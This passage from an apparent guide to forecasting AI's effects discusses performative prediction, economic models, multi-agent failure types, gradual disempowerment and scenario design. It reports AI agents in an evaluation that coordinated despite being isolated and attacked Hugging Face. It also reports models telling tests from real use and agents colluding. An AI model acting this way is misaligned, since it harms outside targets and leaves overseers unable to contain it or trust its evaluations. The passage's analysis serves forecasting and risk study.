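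The stable prediction for the stronger class is 72.2 percent, and 72.2 percent of pupils then pass. A prediction of 75 percent has a slightly lower average squared error (0.2000 instead of 0.2006), even though only 72.5 percent pass. It overstates the pupils' chances, but it also moves the pass rate closer to 100 percent, which makes each pupil's result easier to predict. In general, if *μ* is the distance of the original pass rate from 50 percent and *ε* is the strength of the reaction, the stable prediction is *μ*/(1 − *ε*) from 50 percent and the optimal one is *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*) from it.

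For the weaker class, the optimal prediction is 25 percent, which discourages pupils slightly more than the stable prediction would. A decent school would not want to improve its accuracy by discouraging pupils. "Optimal" in this research means best by the measure of loss the forecaster has chosen, and forecasting error is often a poor choice. The gap between the stable and optimal predictions is tiny here, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable models can be far from optimal.

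If the ministry cares about agents' jobs rather than accuracy, a forecast of 10 thousand job losses is better than the stable forecast of 6.7 thousand, because only 5 thousand people then lose their jobs. The economists might therefore be tempted to exaggerate. But ministers would soon notice that the forecasts were always too high and react less to them, so the economists would lose their credibility for a brief gain.

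### When to publish which number

The economists should publish the self-consistent number for readers who must plan for the outcome but cannot change it. An office that pays unemployment benefits needs to budget for 6.7 thousand claims, and a forecast of 10 thousand would lead it to set aside too much money. The economists should also state how much retraining they assumed, so that the office can revise its budget if the ministry cancels the programme.

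The minister who decides on retraining needs conditional forecasts, such as 10 thousand job losses without a programme and 5 thousand with one designed for 10 thousand agents. The self-consistent number obscures this choice because it already includes a guess about what the minister will do. Sarma and colleagues recommend something similar for AI forecasts in general, arguing that decision-makers can learn little from an event's probability alone about whether their own actions would change it.

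Conditional forecasts are also safer when nobody knows how strongly people will react. The self-consistent forecast falls from 6.7 to 4.5 as the response strengthens from −0.5 to −1.2, while the forecast without retraining stays at 10.

Forecasts can also help bring about the outcomes they predict. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic AI forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development. They compare this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace. The chip industry turned it into a shared plan, and Gordon Moore said it had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Some of the regularity in AI trends may also come from people acting on forecasts, in which case the trends could break if investors stopped believing in them.

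Sometimes either of two conflicting forecasts would come true if enough people believed it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. The bank would have survived if they had believed it would, so data on its finances cannot settle which forecast to publish. Before publishing any forecast, a forecaster should ask who will read it, what they will do about it, and whether it will still be right afterwards.

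### Courts, regulators and professional bodies

Institutions can change the costs that people weigh when they make decisions about AI. In the example of the junior lawyer, using AI for a research memo saves $395 unless the lawyer misses an invented court case, which costs the firm $20,000. If the system adds a 1 percent chance of such an error, the expected cost is $200, so the firm gains by using it. Suppose many firms then adopt the system, and judges, tired of invented cases, impose heavier penalties that raise the cost of an error to $50,000. The expected cost is now $500, which exceeds the $395 saving, so firms lose money by using the same system.

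Institutions could also react in ways that encourage adoption. A professional body might declare that a lawyer who uses an approved system and signs a record of having checked its work has taken reasonable care. The expected penalty for an error would fall, and cautious firms would start using AI. Whether the reaction raises or lowers the penalty, a forecaster who treated it as fixed would get adoption wrong, even if they knew the system's error rate exactly.

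Institutions tend to change in jumps. A single court ruling can change the liability of an entire industry overnight, often after years in which nothing happened, whereas customers adjust to a price cut one by one. The timing is hard to predict because regulators face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people unprotected. According to the same review, 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of their most capable systems. Most such measures are voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them law. A forecast to 2030 based on today's voluntary measures therefore assumes that no more of them will become law.

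Public pressure over AI can begin before its effects do. Jedlička argues that people's reactions to AI will depend on how they interpret it, and that they may organise against it or in support of it because of what they expect. A forecaster who tracks only job losses will miss a strike by workers who think they will lose their jobs next year. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a break in social life caused by the expectation that a technological breakthrough is approaching. His historical comparisons make such reactions plausible but give no estimate of how likely or how strong they are. The comparisons are most useful for adding missing actors to a model.

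Rules will also differ between countries, so restricting an activity in one country may move it to another without stopping it. A draft model should therefore specify which law, penalty or professional rule someone would try to change if the forecast started to come true, who has the power to change it, and how long that would take.

### Attackers and defenders

Criminals and their targets deliberately adapt to each other, and both can use AI. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and groups associated with governments use AI tools in real cyberattacks. This evidence comes from security analyses by AI companies, which can observe their own users well but not anyone else's. It also doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Sarma and colleagues recommend judging new capabilities by whether they change the balance between attackers and defenders, which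 depends on how each side uses them.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into hospitals' computers and 2 percent succeed, for 20 break-ins. AI lets them make 4,000 attempts, but it also helps hospitals find weaknesses, which cuts the success rate to 0.5 percent at hospitals that install the new defences.

| Which hospitals have the new defences | Whom attackers choose | Break-ins a year |
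|---|---|---|
| None | Any hospital | 80 |
| Half | Any hospital | 50 |
| Half | Mostly hospitals without them (90% of attempts) | 74 |
| All | Any hospital | 20 |

If every hospital installs the defences, the number of break-ins is the same as before AI. If only half do, the number depends on whether attackers notice which hospitals are undefended. A forecaster who used data from the first few months, when attackers still chose hospitals at random, would predict 50 break-ins instead of 74. The forecast would use the correct success rate for each hospital but miss the attackers' move to undefended ones.

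People without criminal intent also change their behaviour to get a better result. If a bank approved loans more readily for customers with several credit cards because they defaulted less often, applicants would take out more cards, and the number of cards would soon be a poor predictor of repayment. Perdomo and colleagues treat this kind of gaming as a special case of performative prediction. It is also known as Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure when people aim at it.

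AI test scores can also be distorted by how developers and models respond to being tested. Sarma and colleagues report that Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick for conversational style and submitted it to a public leaderboard, and that this version differed substantially from the one Meta released. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A forecast based on test scores may therefore already reflect a developer's or model's reaction to the test. It helps to ask who would gain from changing any quantity a forecast relies on, and how they could most easily do so.

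### Many AI agents at once

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by almost 1,000 points, much of it within a few minutes, and soon recovered most of the loss. A report by two US regulators traced this "flash crash" partly to an investment firm's program for selling 75,000 contracts tied to share prices. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another, which raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. If trading among such programs adds 50,000 contracts to one minute's volume, a 9 percent rule sells 4,500 more in the next, even though no new buyer has appeared.

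Prices stopped falling after trading in the contracts paused automatically for five seconds. Researchers still disagree about how much each trader contributed, and US prosecutors later accused a London trader of making the crash worse with fake orders. But if the regulators' account is roughly right, nobody could have found the problem by testing the selling program alone on an ordinary day.

*AI agents* are systems that pursue a goal with some independence, for example by buying goods or negotiating for a customer. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers mostly test these systems in isolation, although many will soon interact. They divide the failures that can result into three types, based on the agents' goals and whether we want the agents to cooperate.

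| Type of failure | What the agents want | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same thing | Their actions don't fit together | Two cars make way for an ambulance by pulling over to opposite sides |
| Conflict | Different but overlapping things | They miss an outcome that would be better for all | Each takes too much from a shared resource |
| Collusion | To do well in a contest | They cooperate where they should compete | Pricing programs keep petrol expensive |

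Researchers tested miscoordination between two language models by training one on the US rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and the other on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. This shows that two systems can fail together even when each follows its own rules correctly. The experiment doesn't measure how often such failures will happen on real roads, because the researchers deliberately taught the models conflicting rules.

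More capable AI agents should miscoordinate less, because agents that communicate well can agree on a plan. But Hammond and colleagues point out that greater capability could make conflict and collusion worse, since it also makes an agent better at threatening a rival or fixing a price. Forecasters therefore can't assume that all interaction problems will lessen as capabilities rise.

They also list seven conditions that make failures more likely:

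- some agents have information that others lack;
- small changes spread through a network of agents;
- training or competition favours agents with harmful traits;
- agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops;
- agents can't make promises that others trust;
- a group develops abilities or goals that none of its members has;
- attackers exploit the connections between agents.

One experiment shows how small errors can build up in a network. A language model repeatedly rewrote news articles in different styles and answered factual questions about them after each rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. The average loss was about 6 percent per rewrite, which might look acceptable in a test of a single rewrite. Not all of the loss was error, since a rewrite for teenagers, for example, may properly leave out some facts.

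In one experiment, groups of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini models played a game in which each player gains by being selfish but all do better if they cooperate. Later generations inherited successful strategies. The Claude groups cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time, while GPT-4 groups started at around 70 percent and declined, and Gemini groups often fell below 60 percent. The models had similar capabilities, so a capability score would not have predicted how cooperative each group would be.

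Even agents that never interact can fail together if they are copies of the same model. Suppose 100 hospitals each use an AI system that has a 1 percent chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, on average one hospital a day has to manage without the system, and its neighbours can help. If all the hospitals use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, they are all in trouble on the same day, about once every 100 days. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so a forecast of only the average would miss the difference.

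In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated in unplanned ways. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected to find a few agents acting separately, or perhaps a test designed for groups of agents. Instead, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had worked together, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

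A single incident isn't enough to estimate how often this will happen, but it is strong evidence against assuming that agents will act independently just because their developer intended them to. Cotra studies AI risk professionally, and her first guess about the interaction was still wrong. Forecasters who multiply the effect of one agent by the number of agents should ask what would change if the agents could influence one another, or if they all made the same mistake on the same day.

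### Gradual disempowerment

The reactions described so far can stop or redirect an effect of AI, but only if people have the power to react. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could slowly take that power away, even if no AI system seeks power and AI capabilities improve without sudden jumps.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people to do the work, pay taxes and carry out orders, which gives them a reason to keep people educated, healthy and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this dependence because we have never seen a society without it. If AI replaces people in most of these roles, the dependence disappears and deliberate steering also becomes weaker, since a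 strike, for example, achieves little against an employer that doesn't need the strikers.

Each step towards this outcome can make sense to whoever takes it. If a government's tax office automates audits, its welfare office automates decisions and its police automate surveillance, all three become cheaper and faster. They also lose the officials who might have refused an unlawful order, but no department head would see that loss in their own results. A firm that insists on human approval could lose customers to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Expectations can speed the process up, because people have less reason to train for a job they think AI will soon do.

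Earlier machines also replaced workers, and most people ended up better off. Kulveit and colleagues argue that those machines took over narrow tasks and left people the harder ones, whereas AI may eventually compete with people at nearly all mental work. Their argument depends on a strong assumption about AI's capabilities. If some essential tasks still need people, those who do them will keep their bargaining power, much as a few air traffic controllers can ground an airline. But this might protect only a small group and leave everyone else with as little leverage as the airline's passengers.

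Another objection is that institutions keep one another in check. If AI profits replaced wages, for example, the state could tax the profits and support its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this solves the economic problem but makes a political one worse, because citizens would depend on the state for their income and the state would no longer need their taxes. They compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, where governments can ignore their citizens. The comparison supports a tendency but not an inevitable result. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in the source of government revenue. But Norway still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes, so it has not faced the full problem.

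The most important objection is that people would notice and resist. Kulveit and colleagues respond that AI companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and that governments could use AI to detect and stop protests early. Jedlička finds this inadequate, arguing that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, extend current trends, and show a society moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict to change the course of events, possibly long before AI is capable enough to make people unnecessary.

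Jedlička overstates his case, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, elections and even revolution, and explain why they think each would lose its force. But he is right that until then, while employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers, people who see their influence shrinking can use what remains of it to demand limits on AI. Much therefore depends on whether they recognise the danger in time. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why people might not, such as rising living standards that hide the loss, but neither side has evidence about how long people would keep enough influence to act.

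Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible process and don't measure whether it has begun, so forecasters can't get a probability from their paper. It does show that many other forecasts assume voters, workers or officials will correct whatever goes wrong. A forecaster who relies on such a correction should ask what these people could still refuse after the predicted adoption of AI, and how much their refusal would harm the institution.

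## Bracketing the effect with ranges, rival models and scenarios

Forecasters can list ways that courts, criminals and voters might respond to AI, but may be unable to quantify most of them. They can still work out how far apart the plausible outcomes are and which assumptions separate them. The easiest first step is to vary the numbers in a single model. Changing the numbers can't make up for a cause the model omits, so forecasters should then compare that model with others built differently. Once they know which assumptions matter most, they can build a few scenarios around them.

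### Step one: vary the inputs

Many economic forecasts about AI predict *total factor productivity* (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If TFP rises by 1 percent, the same workers and machines produce 1 percent more. Economists often estimate AI's contribution by multiplying four numbers:

> TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those that firms can profitably automate × saving in labour cost × labour's share of the cost

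The formula relies on Hulten's theorem, under which a fall in a task's cost raises TFP by the percentage saving multiplied by the task's share of the economy. If contract review makes up 1 percent of the economy and becomes 10 percent cheaper, TFP rises by 0.1 percent. The theorem is accurate for small changes in an efficient economy but less accurate for large ones.

Two papers from 2024 apply this formula and get results that differ tenfold. Daron Acemoglu's inputs give a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's give 6.8 percent. The inputs in this table come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool where readers can try their own.

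| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Share of the gap | Acemoglu's result if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% | 2.0% |
| Profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% | 1.4% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 | | |

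Changing one input at a time can mislead, as the last column shows. The four separate changes add up to about 2.5 percentage points, but the two results are 6.2 points apart because the inputs multiply one another. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so we can use them to divide up the whole gap. Exposure differs by a factor of 3.0 and the results by a factor of 10.3. The natural logarithms of these factors are 1.10 and 2.33, so exposure accounts for 1.10 / 2.33, or 47 percent, of the gap.

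The width of the range also depends on whether the inputs tend to be high or low together. Suppose each input's two values mark the ends of an 80 percent range, and each input follows a bell curve on the log scale. If the inputs are independent, a high value of one often offsets a low value of another, and the 80 percent range for the TFP gain runs from about 1.1 to 4.3 percent. If they always rise and fall together, it runs from 0.66 to 6.8 percent. The right width is probably between these two, because a better AI system can usually help with more tasks and save more on each, but licensing rules may limit its use however good it is.

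### Which inputs describe the AI

Exposure mainly describes what AI can do, and the share of tasks that firms can profitably automate mainly describes how AI interacts with the economy. The saving in labour cost depends on both, because a firm saves less if its staff have to check all of the system's output. Depending on how we classify the saving, capability accounts for 47 to 64 percent of the gap and interaction for 33 to 50 percent. Cunningham's claim that the disagreement is about the AI therefore holds for at most about two-thirds of the gap between these two papers.

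Other forecasters disagree mainly about how AI will interact with the world. Goldman Sachs expects AI to add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while OECD models barely reach 0.5. According to AI Frontiers, both accept that AI does useful work but disagree about how much regulation, liability and inertia will slow its spread.

The evidence behind Acemoglu's interaction input is weak. Erdil (2025) explains in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, that the 20 percent for exposure comes from research on language models, but the 23 percent for profitability comes from a study of computer vision, which interprets images. A firm that wants to automate visual inspection may have to install cameras and train a system on its own products, but a firm that wants help writing letters can buy a subscription. The profitable share for language models could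 therefore be much higher, or lower if mistakes in letters are expensive.

Erdil himself objects to the exposure figure. He thinks most of AI's future economic gains will come from tasks it cannot yet do, so a list of tasks that today's systems can help with is a poor guide to the next ten years. He reproduces a 2016 table by the computer scientist Andrew Ng of what AI could do, which omits programming, mathematics, image generation and answering questions. These were among AI's best-known abilities by 2025. He accepts that past trends are useful for predicting progress on tasks AI already does tolerably well.

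For other tasks, Erdil reasons from the human brain, which shows that a system with the brain's computing power can do them. The main unknown is how much computation it will take to discover algorithms as good as the brain's. Erdil assumes this amount is equally likely to lie anywhere on a log scale between what developers have already used and 10^45 operations, an upper limit he derives from evolution. If developers increase the total a thousandfold by 2030, they cover three of the 15 or so powers of ten in that range, which gives a 20 percent chance of finding such algorithms by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then adds that other considerations should raise it again. The result depends heavily on the upper limit, because a limit of 10^36 would give 50 percent before these adjustments. The argument is a good reason not to rule out human-level AI by 2030, but it is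 a weak basis for any particular probability.

Erdil's objection also changes Acemoglu's forecast less than one might expect. If AI could help with every task in the economy but the other three inputs stayed the same, the TFP gain would be 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, or 3.3 percent over ten years. That is five times Acemoglu's figure but only half of Aghion and Bunel's. A forecaster who uses this formula to predict an economic transformation also has to argue that more capable AI would be profitable to use on a much larger share of tasks and would save much more on each one. Both are plausible, but AI being able to help with more tasks doesn't imply either.

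### Step two: change the structure

The efficiency formula treats AI as a one-off improvement and leaves out new investment, unemployment and the possibility that AI will speed up research. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic, starts from nearly the same formula and adds all three.

Investment makes the largest difference to output. Under the middle of the paper's three sets of inputs, TFP in 2030 is 3.1 percent higher than without AI and GDP is 8.3 percent higher, so using the TFP gain as a forecast of GDP would miss more than half of the effect. As AI takes over work from people, firms need more computers and data centres. The return on capital rises, which attracts investment, and the capital stock ends up 13.8 percent larger.

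Nobody knows how readily investors will supply that capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the price of renting it. If it grew by only 1 percent for each such rise, GDP would be 6.4 percent higher than without AI and the average wage 1.6 percent lower. If investors supplied any amount of capital at today's return, GDP would be 10.0 percent higher and the average wage 5.6 percent higher. When capital is scarce, its owners can charge more and keep more of the gain. The AI is the same in every case, so a forecaster could predict its capabilities and adoption perfectly and still not know whether the average wage would rise or fall.

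To include unemployment, Korinek and colleagues divide workers into two groups. About 62 percent are in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, and the rest are in jobs such as construction that AI does not directly affect. Cognitive workers who lose their jobs have to look for work mostly in the other group, where they are at a disadvantage. A software engineer, for example, can't quickly become an electrician. How many people lose their jobs depends on how fast cognitive wages fall. The results below use the paper's most extreme inputs and compare wages and GDP in 2030 with what they would be without AI.

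| How fast cognitive wages adjust | Cognitive wages | Cognitive unemployment | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | −42% | 2.6% | +37% |
| Half of the gap each year | −11.5% | 17.9% | +32% |
| A tenth of the gap each year | +2.8% | 24.0% | +29% |

GDP rises by about a third however wages adjust, but cognitive unemployment could be below its normal rate of 2.9 percent or above 20 percent. A growth forecast would therefore be of little use to a labour ministry trying to predict unemployment.

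AI adds surprisingly little to the stock of ideas in this model. With the extreme inputs, GDP is 32 percent higher in 2030, and so is the research budget, which is a share of GDP. But ideas get harder to find, so 1 percent more research eventually yields only about 0.35 percent more ideas. A permanent 32 percent increase in research would raise the stock of ideas by about 10 percent (1.32^0.35 ≈ 1.10), but this takes decades, and by 2030 the stock is only 0.6 percent larger.

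In this model, though, new ideas never improve the AI. AI Frontiers contrasts technologies that make a country richer once with AI that produces ideas and so keeps raising the rate of growth. In its example, growth rises from 2 percent in the first year to 8 percent in the fifth and 25 percent in the tenth. If growth rises in equal steps between those years, the economy nearly triples in a decade, while steady growth of 2 percent would make it 22 percent larger. Korinek and colleagues' model can produce fast growth if a forecaster assumes rapid gains in AI, but it can't produce an explosive acceleration driven by AI's effect on research. They say their estimate of the research effect is likely a lower bound. Anthropic's public guide to the model, *What will our economic future look like?*, reports that more than one outside reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could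 accelerate technological progress.

The model also omits the effect of job losses on spending. If dismissed office workers stop eating out, restaurants lay off waiters, and unemployment rises further. A boom in building data centres would push unemployment down. We can't tell from the model which effect would be larger.

### When agreement among models is weak evidence

Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 percent is close to the 0.7 percent that Korinek and colleagues get from their most modest inputs, but neither confirms the other because the two calculations use almost the same formula and inputs. Both assume that 20 percent of work is exposed to AI and that using AI cuts costs by about a quarter. Korinek and colleagues expect firms to use AI for 20 percent of the exposed work, and Acemoglu expects 23 percent. The main difference is the horizon, since one calculation covers six years and the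 other ten.

Averaging several models reduces error much less when the models share assumptions. Suppose ten models each have a typical error of 1 percentage point. If their errors are independent, their average has a typical error of about 0.3 points. If the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.8, because they share most of their equations, the average has a typical error of √(0.8 + 0.2/10), or about 0.9 points. The average would then be only slightly more accurate than a single model, even though the ten models agreed closely.

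Climate economists, who have studied this problem for longer, use *integrated assessment models*, which combine a model of the economy with a model of the climate, to estimate the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon. The best known is DICE, which William Nordhaus first developed in 1992. In DICE-2016, the share of output lost to warming rises smoothly with the square of the temperature. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) reviews studies that change such features. In one study, adding five climate tipping risks that can trigger one another, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, raised the estimated damage from a tonne of carbon nearly eightfold. Even an apparently technical change, advancing an earlier version of DICE in ten-year steps instead of one-year steps, raised the resulting carbon tax by up to about 50 percent.

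A thousand runs of a smooth-curve model with different numbers could agree closely, yet all would leave out tipping points. To avoid this, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, recombined published components into 100 different model structures. Each structure has separate components for population and economic growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions, and damages. The components for population and growth and for damages most affected how costly a wrong climate policy would be. The worst outcomes came from structures in which warming slows economic growth rather than only reducing output in a given year. AI forecasters face much the same question about whether AI raises output once or keeps raising growth.

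Even 100 structures provide fewer than 100 independent estimates, because they reuse the same components. If a researcher had three versions of each of the four components, they could build 81 models, but each version of the damage component would appear in 27 of them. If two of those versions shared a mistake, 54 of the 81 models would contain it. Rennels and colleagues also warn against giving every structure equal weight and averaging the results, since this assumes that we have no reason to trust one structure more than another and hides which assumption most affects the result.

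Shared assumptions also affect one of the main results of Korinek and colleagues. Cognitive employment falls in all three of their scenarios, but this is not strong evidence that it will fall, because all three assume that AI creates fewer new tasks than it automates, and that when a task becomes 1 percent cheaper, people want only about half a percent more of it. If AI created as many tasks as it automated, and demand rose by more than 1 percent for each 1 percent fall in cost, cognitive employment would grow under the same equations. Some reviewers questioned whether occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all.

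A forecaster comparing rival models should write down what each assumes about demand, new tasks, investment and research. If several models share an assumption, their agreement on any result that depends on it counts as one piece of evidence. The most useful model to add is one that changes an assumption all the others share, even if the new model is cruder.

### Step three: build scenarios

A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future. A forecaster can use it to combine assumptions that belong together and work out their consequences, without necessarily estimating how likely they are. Korinek and colleagues describe three scenarios for the United States in 2030 and assign no probabilities to them.

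All three start from estimates that, in mid-2026, AI affects 14 percent of the economy's tasks and people use it for 10 percent of the work on those tasks, or about 1.4 percent of all work. Their assumptions for 2030 differ widely.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work on those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
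| Productivity gain where people use AI (log gain) | 35% (0.30) | 57% (0.45) | 123% (0.80) |
| Share of AI's work that it does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

The model turns these assumptions, together with others about how easily people find new jobs, into the following results.

| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
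| TFP, compared with no AI | | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the modest scenario, AI's effect would be hard to find in national statistics. In the substantial scenario, growth exceeds the 4.7 percent reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom, but unemployment stays low by historical standards. In the extreme scenario, unemployment exceeds the annual peak of just under 10 percent that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Workers as a group earn about as much as they would have without AI, because they receive a much smaller share of a much larger economy. Cognitive workers' wages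 are 11.5 percent lower than without AI, while other workers' wages are 34 percent higher.

In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists who assumed that AI would outperform people at most tasks by 2030 gave a median growth forecast of 3.3 percent a year for 2025–2029. In the model's substantial scenario, where AI affects only 30 percent of tasks, growth over those years averages about 3.6 percent. If the economists took that assumption seriously, they must have expected far more resistance to AI than the model allows for.

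Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and ran the answers through the model. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions required for the model, and they may have been more confident about AI than the rest. Some reviewers of the model thought its extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought its modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data.

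### Separating capability from adoption

Capability and adoption increase together across the three scenarios, so the extreme scenario's results can't show how much each contributes. But capable AI need not be widely used. Korinek said in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that AI will have no economic impact if nobody uses it, however amazing it is.

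Korinek and colleagues do not publish mixed cases, but anyone can calculate them roughly by putting the paper's inputs into its simplified formula. For extreme AI capabilities with modest adoption, the TFP gain is

> 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 4.8%

where 0.50 is the share of tasks that AI affects, 0.20 is the adoption rate, 0.80 is the log gain and 0.60 is labour's share of income. The table gives all nine combinations. The figures on the diagonal from 0.7 to 14.4 percent match the published scenarios, though the full model gives 13.4 percent for the extreme one because the simplified formula is less accurate for large changes.

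| TFP gain by 2030 | Modest adoption (20%) | Substantial adoption (40%) | Extreme adoption (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest capability | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Substantial capability | 1.6% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Extreme capability | 4.8% | 9.6% | 14.4% |

Going from modest to extreme capability multiplies the gain by 6.7 if adoption stays fixed, while the same change in adoption multiplies it by 3 if capability stays fixed. On a log scale, adoption accounts for about 37 percent of the gap between 0.7 and 14.4 percent. The two factors aren't fully separate, because the paper's starting figure for the tasks that AI affects comes from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models at work, so it partly measures adoption.

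Some combinations give almost the same TFP gain but have very different effects on workers. Extreme capability with modest adoption raises TFP by 4.8 percent, with AI used for 10 percent of all work. Substantial capability with extreme adoption raises it by 4.9 percent, with AI used for 18 percent. If AI does the same proportion of that work alone in both cases, nearly twice as much work moves from people to machines in the second.

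### Choosing scenarios that differ in interaction

To learn about interactions, a forecaster should write scenarios that hold AI's capabilities fixed and vary how people and firms respond to them. Three scenarios that run from slow to fast mostly lead readers to argue about speed.

Korinek and colleagues do this when they vary the supply of capital or how fast wages adjust, and in a footnote they change several assumptions at once. They keep the substantial scenario's capabilities and adoption but assume that AI does 90 percent of its work alone, no new tasks are created for people, capital is scarcer, and displaced workers have much poorer prospects of changing occupation. GDP is still 7.2 percent higher than without AI, compared with 8.3 percent in the original scenario. But labour income, which was 1.4 percent higher in the original, is now about 7 percent lower than without AI, a loss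 equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Protecting the income of cognitive occupations would take 84 percent of the gain in GDP. A government can learn more about what could go wrong from this case than from another scenario with faster AI, and the case uses only values within the ranges the paper considers.

To design scenarios like this, the forecaster can pick two questions about interaction whose answers are uncertain and strongly affect the decision. For the labour ministry, these are whether firms pass on their savings to customers and whether other employers are hiring. Suppose a country has 100,000 customer-service agents and AI halves the labour needed for each query. If firms cut their prices and demand responds fairly strongly, 15,000 agents lose their jobs over two years. If firms keep the savings as profit, 50,000 do. Finding new work takes five months when other employers are hiring and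 15 months when they aren't. The number out of work at a typical time in the second year is the number dismissed each month multiplied by the length of the search in months.

| Agents out of work | Others are hiring (5 months) | Others aren't hiring (15 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Firms cut prices | 3,100 | 9,400 |
| Firms keep the savings | 10,400 | 31,300 |

The AI system is the same in all four scenarios, but the number out of work varies tenfold. Two of the totals are close to 10,000 and would look much the same in the unemployment figures, although one reflects many people passing quickly through unemployment and the other reflects fewer people staying unemployed for longer. The ministry would need to know which it was facing, because training people for jobs is of little use when there are no vacancies.

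Each combination should also be possible. If AI is cutting jobs in every industry at once, for example, it would be odd to assume that other employers are hiring freely. Before dropping a combination that makes no sense, the forecaster should try to explain how it might happen, since the explanation may reveal an actor the forecast left out.

At least one scenario should include a deliberate government response. Anthropic's model leaves out government policy and, as Brown (2026) notes in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, political obstacles such as opposition to data centres and demands to pause AI development. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Some of them would know how to organise a campaign or write a law, and governments would be under great pressure to act well before 2030. They might slow adoption, tax capital or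 pay people to retrain, and each policy would lead to a different result. Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the paper on the model, told Brown that the scenarios are "not predetermined" and that people have some say over which one happens.

### Why vivid scenarios seem too likely

Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to imagine but less likely to come true. Suppose a story about AI and jobs has five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening if the previous ones have. The whole story then has a probability of 0.8^5, or about 33 percent, even though each step seems likely.

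Experts make this mistake too. In a study published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. An invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break for any reason, but the forecasters who read about the invasion gave the higher probability, because the invasion supplied a cause that made the break easier to believe.

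Readers of a detailed scenario such as *AI 2027* may wrongly dismiss its outcome if one step fails to happen on time, although the outcome could still come about in another way. Detail helps show how one event might lead to another and gives critics something specific to dispute, but it should have little influence on the probability readers assign to the outcome.

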